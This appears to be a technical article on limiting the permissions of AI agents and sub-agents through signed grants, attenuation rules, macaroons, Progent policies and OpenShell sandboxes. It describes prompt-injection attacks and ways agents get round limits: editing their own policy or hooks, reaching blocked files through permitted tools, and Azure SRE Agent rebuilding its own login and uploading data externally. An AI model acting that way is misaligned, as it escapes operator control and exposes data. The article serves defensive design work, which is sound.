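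The gateway then signs a receipt that records its decision, the tool, the time, the policy hash and a hash of the request's inputs. It must save the receipt before it forwards a permitted request or returns a refusal. A receipt is therefore evidence of what the gateway decided, but not that the tool did what the agent asked.

An envelope lists tools, not directories, so the gateway would let the test writer write to /work/shop/src if its file-writing tool is on the list. The receipt includes a hash of the inputs, so an investigator who still has the request can confirm which file the sub-agent asked for.

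Michalak's draft expired in October 2026, six months after its last revision, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, now lists it as archived. It was an individual submission with no assigned route to publication as a standard, so nobody is required to follow its "MUST" rules. The IETF (2026) also lists a patent disclosure that Michalak's company, Nivalto, filed about the first version.

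The draft is a design without test results, and some of its rules still conflict. For example, the agent has to present its envelope with each request. But the gateway has to reject any combination of envelope and session it has seen recently, to stop attackers from reusing stolen envelopes. Read literally, this would block the agent's second request. An implementer could fix this by giving each request its own number, but somebody would have to specify that.

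### Who holds the signing key?

All of these schemes depend on keeping private keys away from the agent. Suppose the shop-operations key is a file in the developer's home directory, and the main agent runs under the developer's account. An injected prompt could make the agent write a broader manifest, sign it with the key and start a new sub-agent under it. The runtime would find nothing wrong. The consequences differ between keys:

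| Key | What it signs | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's key | Manifests, identity cards or envelopes | Give itself or its sub-agents broader limits |
| Agent's own key | Its messages and, in InterSAGE, the record of its actions | Forge that record, or let another program act in its name |
| Gateway's key | AgentROA receipts | Forge evidence that the gateway permitted an action |

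AgentROA's draft is unclear about who signs the envelope. In one passage, the gateway checks it against the agent's registered key, but in another, whoever authorised the agent must sign it. Only the authoriser's signature makes sense as a limit, because if the agent's key were enough, an agent that could use that key could write its own permissions.

InterSAGE describes three places to keep an agent's key. The simplest is a file that only its owner's account can read, which Zou and colleagues suggest for development and testing. An agent that runs under the same account, as many coding agents do, can still read the key. The second is the operating system's keychain, and the third is a protected area of the processor that other software, including the operating system, can't read. Michalak requires dedicated security hardware or equivalent secure storage.

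Hiding the key from an agent isn't enough if the agent can still request signatures. In InterSAGE, the agent's program never sees its private key but can ask the local security software to sign for it, and the security argument depends on that software never signing without authorisation. A signing service that accepted any manifest the agent submitted would be as bad as leaving the key in the project directory. It would be safer for a person, or a separate system the agent can't instruct, to approve a manifest's content before anything signs it.

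*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), an individual internet draft, gives the signing key to the user instead of the operator. Before the agent's runtime takes control, the user signs the permitted scope, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions, and the signed record goes into a log that allows additions but no changes. The operator then can't quietly broaden what the user agreed to. The log would also help if someone later stole the key. A signature alone doesn't prove when it was made, so without the log the thief could backdate a new permission. But the user's key may well be on the same laptop as the agent.

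## How does a parent pass a narrower manifest to a sub-agent?

To start the test writer, the main agent asks the runtime for a sub-agent with certain permissions. The runtime compares the request with the main agent's current grant and starts the sub-agent only if the request doesn't exceed that grant in any respect. Limiting the sub-agent's permissions this way is called attenuation. The main agent's model can write the request because it has the details of the subtask, but it shouldn't do the comparison, since anyone who steered the model with an injected prompt would then control the result.

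### The attenuation rule

Let a grant be *G* = (*P*, *H*, *t*, *b*, *d*). *P* is the set of permitted operations, each paired with a path, and *H* is the set of permitted hosts. The grant expires at time *t*, has an unspent budget *b*, and allows *d* further levels of sub-agents. A child's grant attenuates its parent's if all of these hold:

- *P*(child) ⊆ *P*(parent)
- *H*(child) ⊆ *H*(parent)
- *t*(child) ≤ *t*(parent)
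- *b*(child) ≤ *b*(parent)
- *d*(child) < *d*(parent)

The runtime compares sets of credentials the same way it compares sets of hosts. A sub-agent's depth must be lower than its parent's, so every chain of sub-agents ends, and an agent with depth 0 can't start any.

*P* contains pairs of an operation and a path, such as (write, /work/shop/tests/cart_test.py). The main agent may write in some directories but only read /work/common. If operations and paths were compared separately, a request to write in /work/common would pass both checks.

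*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an untested architecture proposal, adopts the same rule. It also requires logs to record which delegation each action belongs to, because an ordinary trace can contain every call without showing whose authority the agent used.

Suppose the main agent has used 25 of its 60 minutes, and the operator has given it a depth of 1. It could make either of these requests:

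| | Main agent holds | Narrow request | Wide request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | /work/shop/\*\*, /work/common/\*\* | /work/shop/\*\* | /work/shop/\*\* |
| Write | /work/shop/src/\*\*, /work/shop/tests/\*\* | /work/shop/tests/\*\* | /work/shop/\*\* |
| Run | pytest | pytest | pytest |
| Hosts | packages.example.com:443 | none | none |
| Expires | 18:00 | 18:00 | 18:00 |
| Minutes | 35 left | 20 | 20 |
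| Depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | | accepted | refused |

The wide request fails because one line asks for write access to all of /work/shop, and the main agent can write in only two of the directories there. Its model could easily produce that line because the agent may read all of /work/shop. With the wider access, the test writer could change /work/shop/pytest.ini, a settings file that can control which tests run.

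The runtime could instead trim the wide request to the part that fits, but then the sub-agent would start with less access than its parent planned for. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime from Amazon that refuses such requests rather than trimming them.

### Comparing two path patterns

To accept the narrow request, the runtime must confirm that every file matching `/work/shop/tests/**` also matches one of the main agent's write patterns. When both patterns are a directory followed by `/**`, it can split each directory path at the slashes and check whether the child's list of parts begins with the parent's full list.

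| | Child's parts | Parent's parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow request | work, shop, tests | work, shop, tests | within |
| Wide request | work, shop | work, shop, src | wider |
| Wide request | work, shop | work, shop, tests | wider |

Comparing the text character by character would be a mistake. `/work/shop-old` begins with the characters `/work/shop`, but it is a different directory.

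This method can refuse a request that looks harmless. If the main agent had separate permission for each existing subdirectory of `/work/shop`, a request for `/work/shop/**` would still fail. That is the right result, because the request would also cover any subdirectory created later.

Patterns with a wildcard in the middle, such as `/work/*/tests/**`, need a more general comparison that some software won't be able to make. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual internet draft, allows three results: no broader, broader and undecided. Only "no broader" permits the delegation. In one of the draft's examples, a policy recognises the purposes "research" and "marketing" without defining whether either includes the other, so an agent that holds one can't pass on the other.

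Schrock also points out that a chain can widen even if every step passes. Somebody could define a comparison in which the child's manifest is no broader than the parent's, and the grandchild's is no broader than the child's, but the grandchild's is broader than the parent's. The draft then requires the software to refuse the grandchild. Directories don't have this problem, because anything inside /work/shop/tests is also inside /work/shop.

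### What Claude Code sub-agents inherit by default

The attenuation rule sets only an upper limit, so a sub-agent can have all of its parent's rights apart from the depth. This is close to the default in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the built-in sub-agents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, though most have fewer tools. In *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default*, a post on the vendor Waxell's blog, Kelly reports that Anthropic's Agent SDK, which developers use to build their own agents, also gives a sub-agent every available tool if it has no tool list. Kelly writes that the SDK by default allows three levels of sub-agents and 20 running at once, with no cap on spending.

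Claude Code users can limit a sub-agent's tools. They can also write a deny rule that blocks one type of sub-agent or removes the tool that starts sub-agents. But the allow rules in the settings file apply to the whole session, so they can't give the main agent and a test-writing sub-agent access to different directories.

Another setting gives a sub-agent its own copy of the repository and makes shell commands fail if they would run in the original. This helps stop agents from overwriting each other's work. The setting doesn't narrow what the sub-agent can read, because the copy contains the whole repository.

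Claude Code reads sub-agent definitions from a folder in the project, among other places, and usually picks up changes within seconds. A cautious operator would keep that folder out of the agent's write paths, because an agent that could edit it might add tools to the definition of the next sub-agent it starts.

### Macaroons: narrowing a token without asking anyone

In the worked example, the runtime has to approve each delegation. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token for cloud services that its holder can narrow without approval. The issuing service can still detect any attempt to widen the token.

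The design relies on a keyed hash called HMAC, which computes a short fingerprint from a key and a message. Nobody can feasibly produce the right fingerprint without the key, or work out the key from the fingerprint. Suppose a file service controls /work/shop and keeps a secret root key *K*. It issues a token for writing to the main agent, which narrows it for the test writer:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token number)

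*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "write only in /work/shop/src or /work/shop/tests")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "write only in /work/shop/tests")

Each fingerprint is the key for the next. The main agent's token consists of the token number, the first restriction and *s*₁. The main agent computes *s*₂ from *s*₁ without contacting the service. It then gives the test writer the token number, both restrictions and *s*₂, but not *s*₁. When the test writer presents this token, the service recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the last value with *s*₂. It also checks the request against every restriction in the token.

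To widen its access, the test writer would have to remove the second restriction. The service would then require *s*₁, which the test writer can't work out from *s*₂. The test writer could add a restriction such as "write only in /work", but this wouldn't widen its access because the earlier restrictions would still apply.

Macaroons therefore don't need an algorithm for comparing patterns. Every added restriction (a "caveat" in the paper) can only remove access. The disadvantage is that people discover mistakes later. If the main agent added "write only in /work/billing", the token would be valid but permit nothing, and nobody would notice until the sub-agent's first write failed.

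In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, an online forum holds a token for blocks 100 to 500 of a storage service. The forum derives a token for one user that works only for block 235, works only from one network address, and expires sooner than the forum's token. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that the user belongs to a particular group.

Only a service that knows the root key can check a macaroon, unlike an ordinary digital signature, which anyone with the public key can check. Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it unless a caveat ties it to a particular user or machine. If the test writer can read the file where the main agent keeps its token, it can use that wider token instead of its own.

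### DelegateGuard: narrowing the purpose and the destination

Limits on paths don't control where an agent sends what it has read. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on an action's purpose, the kind of data involved and the destination. Labels such as `contract.confidential` identify the kind of data, and the program that fetches the data, not the model, is supposed to attach them. Purposes are slash-separated text, which the system compares like directory paths.

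In one example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract. The main agent holds the purpose `contract.summarize`, may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and may send data to the user or to an internal destination. It starts a formatter with the purpose `contract.summarize/format`, which may only transform and transmit, and only to the user. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send its clauses to an outside web address. If the main agent tries to include that address in the formatter's grant, the system rejects the grant before the formatter starts.

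DelegateGuard checks labels, operations and destinations separately, so a grant permits every combination of the ones it lists. If a single grant lets an agent send customer records to the sales database and meeting times to a calendar, the agent can also send customer records to the calendar. Issuing two separate grants prevents this.

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 test cases by combining five office workflows, three places to hide an instruction and three types of attack. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 cases respectively, and DelegateGuard blocked every one of these actions. The models readily followed injected instructions, but the result is weak evidence about DelegateGuard because each attack needed something outside the grant, so any correct comparison with the grant would have blocked it.

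In a harder test with longer conversations between agents, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and all 45 legitimate runs succeeded. All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent has to post a comment that outsiders can read, and a hijacked agent can put a secret in that comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores message content can't prevent this. A harmless comment and one with a secret can have the same purpose, labels, operation and destination, so the monitor has to treat them alike. In another test, a filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

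DelegateGuard and a fixed list of permitted destinations each had three leaks on 26 attacks designed to be harder. Because DelegateGuard tracks delegation, it blocked ten other cases that the fixed list allowed. In five, a sub-agent tried to act after its parent's task had been cancelled, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

The design's protection depends on a narrow first grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to that grant, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded, although the comparison code hadn't changed. The design also assumes that labels are correct and that every action passes through the monitor.

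### L3M: proofs about a tree of agents

Tests cover only the delegations that somebody thought to try. Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved properties of the code that compares grants. If a change breaks one of these proofs, L3M no longer builds.

When an L3M agent asks to start a child agent, the runtime reads the parent's grant from a ledger that ordinary agents can't edit. No agent can issue a grant to itself. The right to start children has three levels. At the middle level, a parent may start only children that end when the call that started them returns.

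A proof checked in Lean shows that when a child starts, its grant never exceeds its parent's. In L3M, however, even a direct child of the root can exceed the root's grant, because a child also receives access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. The theorem therefore limits each agent in the tree to the root's grant plus the branches and mailboxes of its ancestors.

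Grants can also change after an agent has started. The runtime compares a new grant with the issuer's own grant, so a grandparent can give an agent something its parent lacks. If a human issues a new grant partway through, the theorem about the whole tree no longer applies.

The proofs also rely on software that Eisenach and colleagues did not verify, including the Linux kernel and Git. They say they have proved properties of individual checks, but that their case for the whole runtime is an argument, not a proof.

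The L3M experiments measured how much work restricted agents can do, not whether delegation is safe. Claude Opus 5 had three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. L3M solved 41.7% with a shell, and 27.0% without one, when every tool was either reversible or limited in advance. Claude Code solved 59.5% with its permission checks turned off. L3M's designers hadn't tuned it, so the gap between it and Claude Code doesn't measure how much restrictions reduce performance. The drop from 41.7% to 27.0% is a better guide, but it reflects the loss of the shell, not the narrowing of grants between agents.

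### Why a budget needs shared state

A parent can copy a path or an expiry time to any number of sub-agents without exceeding its own limits. Ten agents that may write in /work/shop/tests until 18:00 still can't write anywhere else or any later. A budget is different because each agent that spends from it leaves less for the others.

Suppose the main agent may make 100 more model calls and starts two sub-agents with limits of 60 each. Both limits are below 100, so each passes the attenuation rule, but together the sub-agents can make 120 calls. Signing the limits doesn't help, because neither signed limit changes when the other sub-agent makes a call. A depth limit doesn't help either, because it restricts how many levels of sub-agents there can be but not how many sub-agents each level can have.

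Schrock's draft therefore combines each signed grant with a record in a shared database, which calculates

remaining = total − consumed − reserved.

To start the first sub-agent, the main agent reserves 60 of its 100 available calls. The database then permanently deducts those 60 from the main agent's budget and registers the sub-agent with a budget of 60. When the main agent requests another 60, the database rejects the request because only 40 remain.

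The database has to check the remaining budget and reserve part of it in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both find 100 calls available and both succeed. For the same reason, every program that accepts the grant has to use the same database. Two separate databases could each allow the full 100 calls, and comparing their records later would reveal the excess calls only after they had happened.

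A program might also crash after sending an order to a supplier but before receiving a reply, so nobody knows whether the order went through. Under the draft's rules, the money still counts as spent from the agent's budget. This can waste part of the budget if the order failed, but a refund could let the agent spend the same money twice if it went through.

L3M counts its budget in model calls and treats each child's share as a loan. The runtime refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left, and the loan returns to the parent when the child retires. For one batch of loans, Lean has checked that

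sum of the children's limits + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's limit.

Eisenach and colleagues have not yet proved this for a whole run, in which agents keep borrowing and returning calls.

### Should the holder or the owner limit delegation?

Under the attenuation rule, a parent may pass on anything it holds. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) argue that the owner of the data should also have a say. They work on dataspaces, in which organisations share data under contracts that software partly enforces. A company that shares a customs document has a contract with the recipient, but it knows nothing about the sub-agents that the recipient's agent might start.

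Their example is a certificate of origin. It contains public facts such as the country of origin, commercial figures such as the declared value, and identities such as the recipient of the goods. The main agent may read the public facts and commercial figures, and identities only in anonymised form. The owner sets a lower ceiling for sub-agents, which may read only the public facts, only for customs clearance, and only one level below the main agent. Under this ceiling, a sub-agent may check product codes but not look up the recipient.

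The attenuation rule alone would also stop the recipient lookup, because the main agent doesn't hold the names. The declared value better illustrates the disagreement. The main agent may read that value, so under the attenuation rule it could let a sub-agent do the same, but the owner's ceiling forbids this.

Systems such as macaroons let the holder choose how to narrow access, because the holder knows how it will divide the work. Lee and Lee reply that an owner can decide which fields, actions and purposes are acceptable, and how many levels of sub-agents to allow, without knowing this. The holder can still narrow access further within those limits.

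Lee and Lee acknowledge that holder-controlled tokens have practical advantages. Some systems can check such tokens offline, and a holder can cut off one sub-agent without affecting the others. In their design, every action needs a decision from a policy server, and cutting off one sub-agent means amending the contract. They tested other parts of their system but not this one.

An owner's ceiling is probably unnecessary when one developer owns everything the agents use. It would matter in the running example if another team owned /work/common. That team might be willing to let the main agent, but not its sub-agents, read the directory. Under the attenuation rule alone, the main agent could give the test writer access to the schema file without asking the team.

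### What a parent can put in a prompt

Even without that access, the test writer can learn what is in /work/common/schema.json, because attenuation limits which resources a sub-agent can access but not what the main agent can tell it. The main agent is allowed to read the file and writes the test writer's prompt, so it can paste the schema there. The test writer then doesn't have to open the file, and the enforcement point has no request to refuse. Lee and Lee acknowledge the same gap in their design, where the main agent could look something up and paste the result into a sub-agent's prompt.

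Pasting the schema is harmless and may be the easiest way to get the tests written. Pasting confidential text into the prompt of a sub-agent that reads web pages is riskier, because an instruction injected in a page could make the sub-agent send the text to any host it is allowed to contact. If the sub-agent uses another company's model, that company also receives the text.

Secrets that grant access are the worst things to put in a sub-agent's prompt. If the main agent pasted in its package token or its own macaroon, the sub-agent might be able to use it directly. An agent that has only a credential's name, as in the example manifests, can't paste the secret itself.

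DelegateGuard treats a message between agents as a data transmission and checks its labels. This works only if the labels stay attached when a model summarises or rewords the data, which the prototype assumes.

Eisenach and colleagues suggest limiting how much one agent can tell another. In their example, an agent that can read private source code has no network access. It sends questions to a second agent that can search the web but can't read the code. If everything the first agent sends is padded to a fixed total of *k* bytes, the second agent can reveal at most 8*k* bits about the code, however much it transmits. This limit assumes that nothing else, such as the timing of the messages, carries information between them. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit. Even 100 bytes could hold a password, so the approach protects a large body of code better than a short secret.

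A hijacked sub-agent could also inject instructions into its parent through the output it returns. For a parent that has to act on bug reports from strangers, Eisenach and colleagues describe a sub-agent with no access to the project or the network. A program gives the sub-agent the bug report and a single question, then passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the parent. A malicious bug report can still cause a wrong answer, but it can affect the parent only through which of the three words is passed on, or about 1.6 bits.

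## How is an undeclared access stopped?

The test-writing sub-agent tries to read /work/billing/api.yaml to check that the shop sends orders to the billing system in the right format. Its manifest doesn't list that file, so something outside the model has to refuse the read. One check may not be enough, because the sub-agent could use its file-reading tool, write a test that opens the file, or download a copy from the company's code server.

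### One file and five places to refuse it

The simplest attempt at undeclared access is a tool call, such as `read_file` with the path /work/billing/api.yaml. A check between the model and its tools compares the tool's name and arguments with the manifest and refuses the call before the tool runs.

Suppose the sub-agent then writes a test file, /work/shop/tests/test_invoice.py, with a line that opens the billing file, and runs pytest. The manifest allows it to write tests and run pytest, so both calls pass, but the check can't control what pytest does next. According to the NVIDIA AI Red Team's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, attackers often get around lists of permitted commands this way, by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one.

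Searching the text of commands for forbidden program names is not enough to stop undeclared access. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to restricting Claude Code, treats such rules as advisory because a script can start the forbidden program or do the same job without it. Claude Code also applies each rule only to the first command in a chain.

When the test runs, pytest must open the billing file through the operating system's kernel, which can block the request using Landlock on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. The restriction covers every process the agent starts, so it applies however the path got into the test. But the kernel has no information about why a process reads a file. If pytest opens /work/shop/src/cart.py, which the manifest permits, the kernel can't distinguish reading the code to test it from reading it to copy it elsewhere.

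Kernel rules also do not stop a tool that runs outside the sandbox, the restricted environment for the agent's programs. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it with the user's rights. Apache Magpie therefore recommends blocking sensitive paths both in the sandbox and in the rules for those tools.

A container or virtual machine can hide /work/billing from the agent, as AgentBound's containers do with directories the user hasn't approved. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel. Neither protects /work/billing if the operator makes all of /work available inside it.

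The sub-agent could also try to download the billing repository from the company's code server. If all outgoing traffic must pass through a network proxy, the proxy can block the connection because the sub-agent's list of permitted hosts is empty. A proxy is less useful against misuse of a permitted host. Unless it decrypts the traffic, it can identify roughly which host a program is contacting but not what the program sends. Apache Magpie's list of permitted hosts includes github.com, where an agent could upload stolen files as well as download code.

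Even if the code server were on the list, it would check for a credential and reject the request, because the sub-agent has no credential. If the sub-agent sent the developer's token, the server would treat the request as the developer's and return the file, because the developer is allowed to read the billing repository. A remote service has detailed records of an account's rights but usually has no information about which agent is using the account, or for what task.

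### Progent: checking every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a tool-call check that makes its decisions without a model. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern, and a rule can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". In Progent's notation, the test writer could have these two rules:

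```
allow  write_file when { path match "^/work/shop/tests/.*" }
forbid write_file when { path match ".*/conftest.py$" },
       fallback return "Ask the main agent to change this file."
```

A Progent policy can use one rule to allow writing in the tests directory and another to block writing to conftest.py, which pytest loads automatically and which can change how every test runs. The rules compare paths as text, so the software has to resolve any `..` in a path before checking it. If the policy refuses an action, its fallback determines whether Progent returns a message to the agent, asks the user or stops the agent.

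When the agent proposes a call, Progent takes the rules for that tool and tries the forbid rules before the allow rules. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold, and if none does, it blocks the call. For a call *c*, this amounts to

allowed(*c*) ⟺ (no forbid rule matches *c*) ∧ (at least one allow rule matches *c*).

The same call under the same policy always gets the same answer, whatever the agent has read.

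A model writes the policy, since nobody could write one by hand for every request. It works from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update. It does this without seeing the tool's result, which could contain an injected instruction. A model reads the result and proposes a new policy only if an update might be needed.

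In an example from the Progent paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email, looking up Slack details and posting. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent then posts the summary.

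The injected instruction might also persuade the model that writes updates to permit sending email. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the current one wouldn't. If there are none, the update is a narrowing and takes effect immediately. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, every automatic update from *P* to *P*′ satisfies

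*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

This is the attenuation rule again, applied to one agent over time instead of to a parent and child.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o, which both ran the agent and wrote the policies. The share of attacks that succeeded depended on how they handled updates:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy, never updated | 2.5% |
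| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second set of attacks, Agent Security Bench, the share that succeeded fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with automatic approval. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

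Shi and colleagues report that agents completed legitimate tasks about as often with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. When they ran the agent on other models, Progent lowered task completion at most slightly when there was no attack, and agents under attack completed more of their tasks with it.

The drop to 1.0% came from the policies themselves, not the solver, because in that test Progent accepted every expansion, to represent a careless user. Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it could read any malicious text. The solver guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but how much this helps depends on the approver's judgment. The approver would have few requests to review, since only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions.

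Shi and colleagues also tried attacks on the model that writes the policy, including some found by automated search, and these succeeded only marginally more often. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop harm done through permitted calls.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with a coordinator and six specialist agents that shared one policy, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. The test-writing agent would need its own policy. Progent supports separate policies for each agent, but they did not test this.

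AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, Slack, travel and office work, where a tool's arguments show most of what a call will do, but the argument `pytest` shows very little of what the tests will do. Progent could stop the test writer from calling `read_file` on the billing file, but it would need help from the operating system to stop a test from opening that file when it runs.

### OpenShell: restricting everything the agent starts

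NVIDIA's OpenShell, a runtime for agents, provides this kind of help. An operator writes one policy file for each sandbox. With the fields from NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, the main agent's file could look like this:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only:  [/usr, /lib, /etc, /work/shop, /work/common]
  read_write: [/tmp, /work/shop/src, /work/shop/tests]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
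process:
  run_as_user: sandbox
  run_as_group: sandbox
network_policies:
  packages:
    endpoints:
      - host: packages.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/pip
```

The agent can't open any path missing from the two file lists, so its tools, pytest and anything pytest starts can't open /work/billing. The `process` section makes the agent run under an account with few rights. The network section lets one program, pip, download packages from one server. The test writer would need a second sandbox, with a policy that drops /work/common, write access to /work/shop/src and the network section. The test writer could still use its language model, because OpenShell routes model requests separately.

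OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox. To let the test writer read /work/common, the operator would have to destroy its sandbox and create another. Network rules can change while the agent runs. When they change, OpenShell closes connections that depend on the old rules, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*.

A program called the supervisor enforces the policy. NVIDIA's product page describes enforcement as outside the agent's workload, but NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* places a supervisor inside each sandbox, where it starts the agent as a restricted child process. The supervisor therefore runs as a separate process from the agent but in the same sandbox. The master copy of the policy is kept outside the sandboxes, in a gateway that manages them all.

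The separation depends on steps the supervisor takes before the agent starts, which NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists in order. The supervisor first puts the agent's process on a private network whose only exit is the proxy, so a program that ignores its proxy settings still can't connect to anything else. The supervisor then gives up administrator rights, applies the Landlock file rules and blocks a list of dangerous requests to the kernel, including those for reading another process's memory.

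The proxy checks which program is making a connection as well as the connection's destination. It gets the program's location from the kernel and computes a hash of the file the first time the program connects. If the agent later replaced /usr/bin/pip with its own program, the hash would differ and the proxy would refuse the connection.

Some default settings are weaker than the policy above:

- If the kernel doesn't support Landlock, OpenShell logs a warning and runs the agent without those file restrictions. The `hard_requirement` setting makes it refuse to start instead.
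- If a network rule doesn't specify a protocol, the proxy checks the host, port and program but not the individual requests. With full access to a host, an agent could upload files there.
- When the proxy does inspect requests, it logs violations but lets them through unless the rule includes `enforcement: enforce`.

NVIDIA recommends starting with the logging mode to find out what the agent needs. This is sensible with harmless test data, but if the operator forgets to switch modes, the detailed restrictions won't block any requests to a permitted host.

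OpenShell can also limit which tools an agent may call on an MCP server, but NVIDIA notes that it doesn't yet check the arguments passed to them. If a remote server had a tool for writing files, OpenShell could allow or block the tool but not confine its writes to one directory. Progent can check those arguments, so the two would work well together. NVIDIA's documentation describes how OpenShell should behave but doesn't include attack tests like Progent's.

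### What does the agent find out?

The sub-agent's attempt to get the billing file fails in each of these systems, but the response differs:

| System | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Progent | A message with the reason for the refusal |
| Landlock on Linux | "Permission denied" |
| Seatbelt on macOS | "Operation not permitted" |
| bubblewrap, which Claude Code uses on Linux | "No such file or directory" |
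| OpenShell's proxy, for an inspected web request | An error listing the host, program, path and missing rule |

As Apache Magpie explains, bubblewrap builds a view of the disk that contains only the permitted paths. The billing file isn't in that view, so bubblewrap doesn't need to refuse a request to open it. Seatbelt leaves the file where it is and rejects the request.

An agent that receives "No such file or directory" will probably conclude that the file doesn't exist. It might search other directories, report that the billing team forgot to add the file, or invent an api.yaml with plausible field names and write tests against it. Those tests could pass while the real billing system rejected every order. A developer reading them would see no sign that a missing permission had caused the problem.

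A "Permission denied" error lets the agent report the right problem, but it also confirms that the file exists, and the agent may look for another way to get it. Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe a similar case in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). During an early test of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens to disk for later use.

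In another test, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the internet. The screenshot was a test image, but it could have been a customer's data. Nobody had attacked the agent in either case.

The wording of a refusal might therefore matter. Progent's default message includes "Please try other tools or arguments". This helps an agent that called the wrong email tool, but for an agent with a shell it is close to a suggestion to work around the restriction. A better message for the test writer would be that its manifest doesn't include the billing file, that it should not look for a copy, and that it can ask its parent. OpenShell's error for web requests similarly includes next steps, and the agent can propose a rule for a developer to review.

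Hiding a path makes more sense when its name is confidential, such as a directory named after an unannounced customer. A clear refusal seems better for ordinary files that somebody might agree to share. An operator whose sandbox hides paths can reduce the confusion by listing the permitted directories in the agent's prompt, so that the agent knows a file that appears to be missing may be outside them.

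### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own policy can grant itself access the policy didn't allow, as the coding agent Amp did when it rewrote its list of permitted commands. NVIDIA's Red Team considers three controls mandatory: limits on network access, a ban on writing outside the project, and a ban on writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

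Configuration files need a separate ban because many of them are inside the project and they can contain commands. A "hook" is a command that the agent's software runs automatically at a set point, such as when the user submits a prompt. Hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. An agent that can't open /work/billing/api.yaml could add a hook that copies the file into /work/shop, then wait for the software to run it. If someone commits the changed settings to a shared repository, the hook also reaches everyone who downloads the project.

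The Red Team accepts user approval for most other writes outside the project, but not for changes to configuration files, which users have to make by hand. This is inconvenient when someone wants the agent's help with its own settings, but it avoids relying on a prompt that a tired user might approve without reading.

Within /work/shop, the main agent in the running example can write only in the src and tests directories, so it cannot change settings stored directly in /work/shop. OpenShell's `include_workdir` option would remove this protection, because it makes the agent's whole working directory writable and OpenShell's file policy has no list of exceptions. With that option on, the operator would have to keep the agent's settings outside that directory.

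Write protection alone would not have prevented the GitHub incident, because Azure SRE Agent only had to read the code that controlled it. A list of permitted directories is fairly harmless for an agent to read, and it can help the agent request the right access. Login code and credentials are much more useful for getting around restrictions.

### Azure SRE Agent in operation

Microsoft's first design put the software that ran the model, the code the model wrote, the policy checks and the credentials on one machine. A policy check could examine a command before it ran, but the agent could inspect the check and could have changed or stopped it. Microsoft then moved the agent's tools and the code it writes into a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and kept the policy and the software that runs the model outside. Mehta and Agarwal write that the virtual machine's network connections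 are now blocked by default, so an attempt to upload another screenshot would fail.

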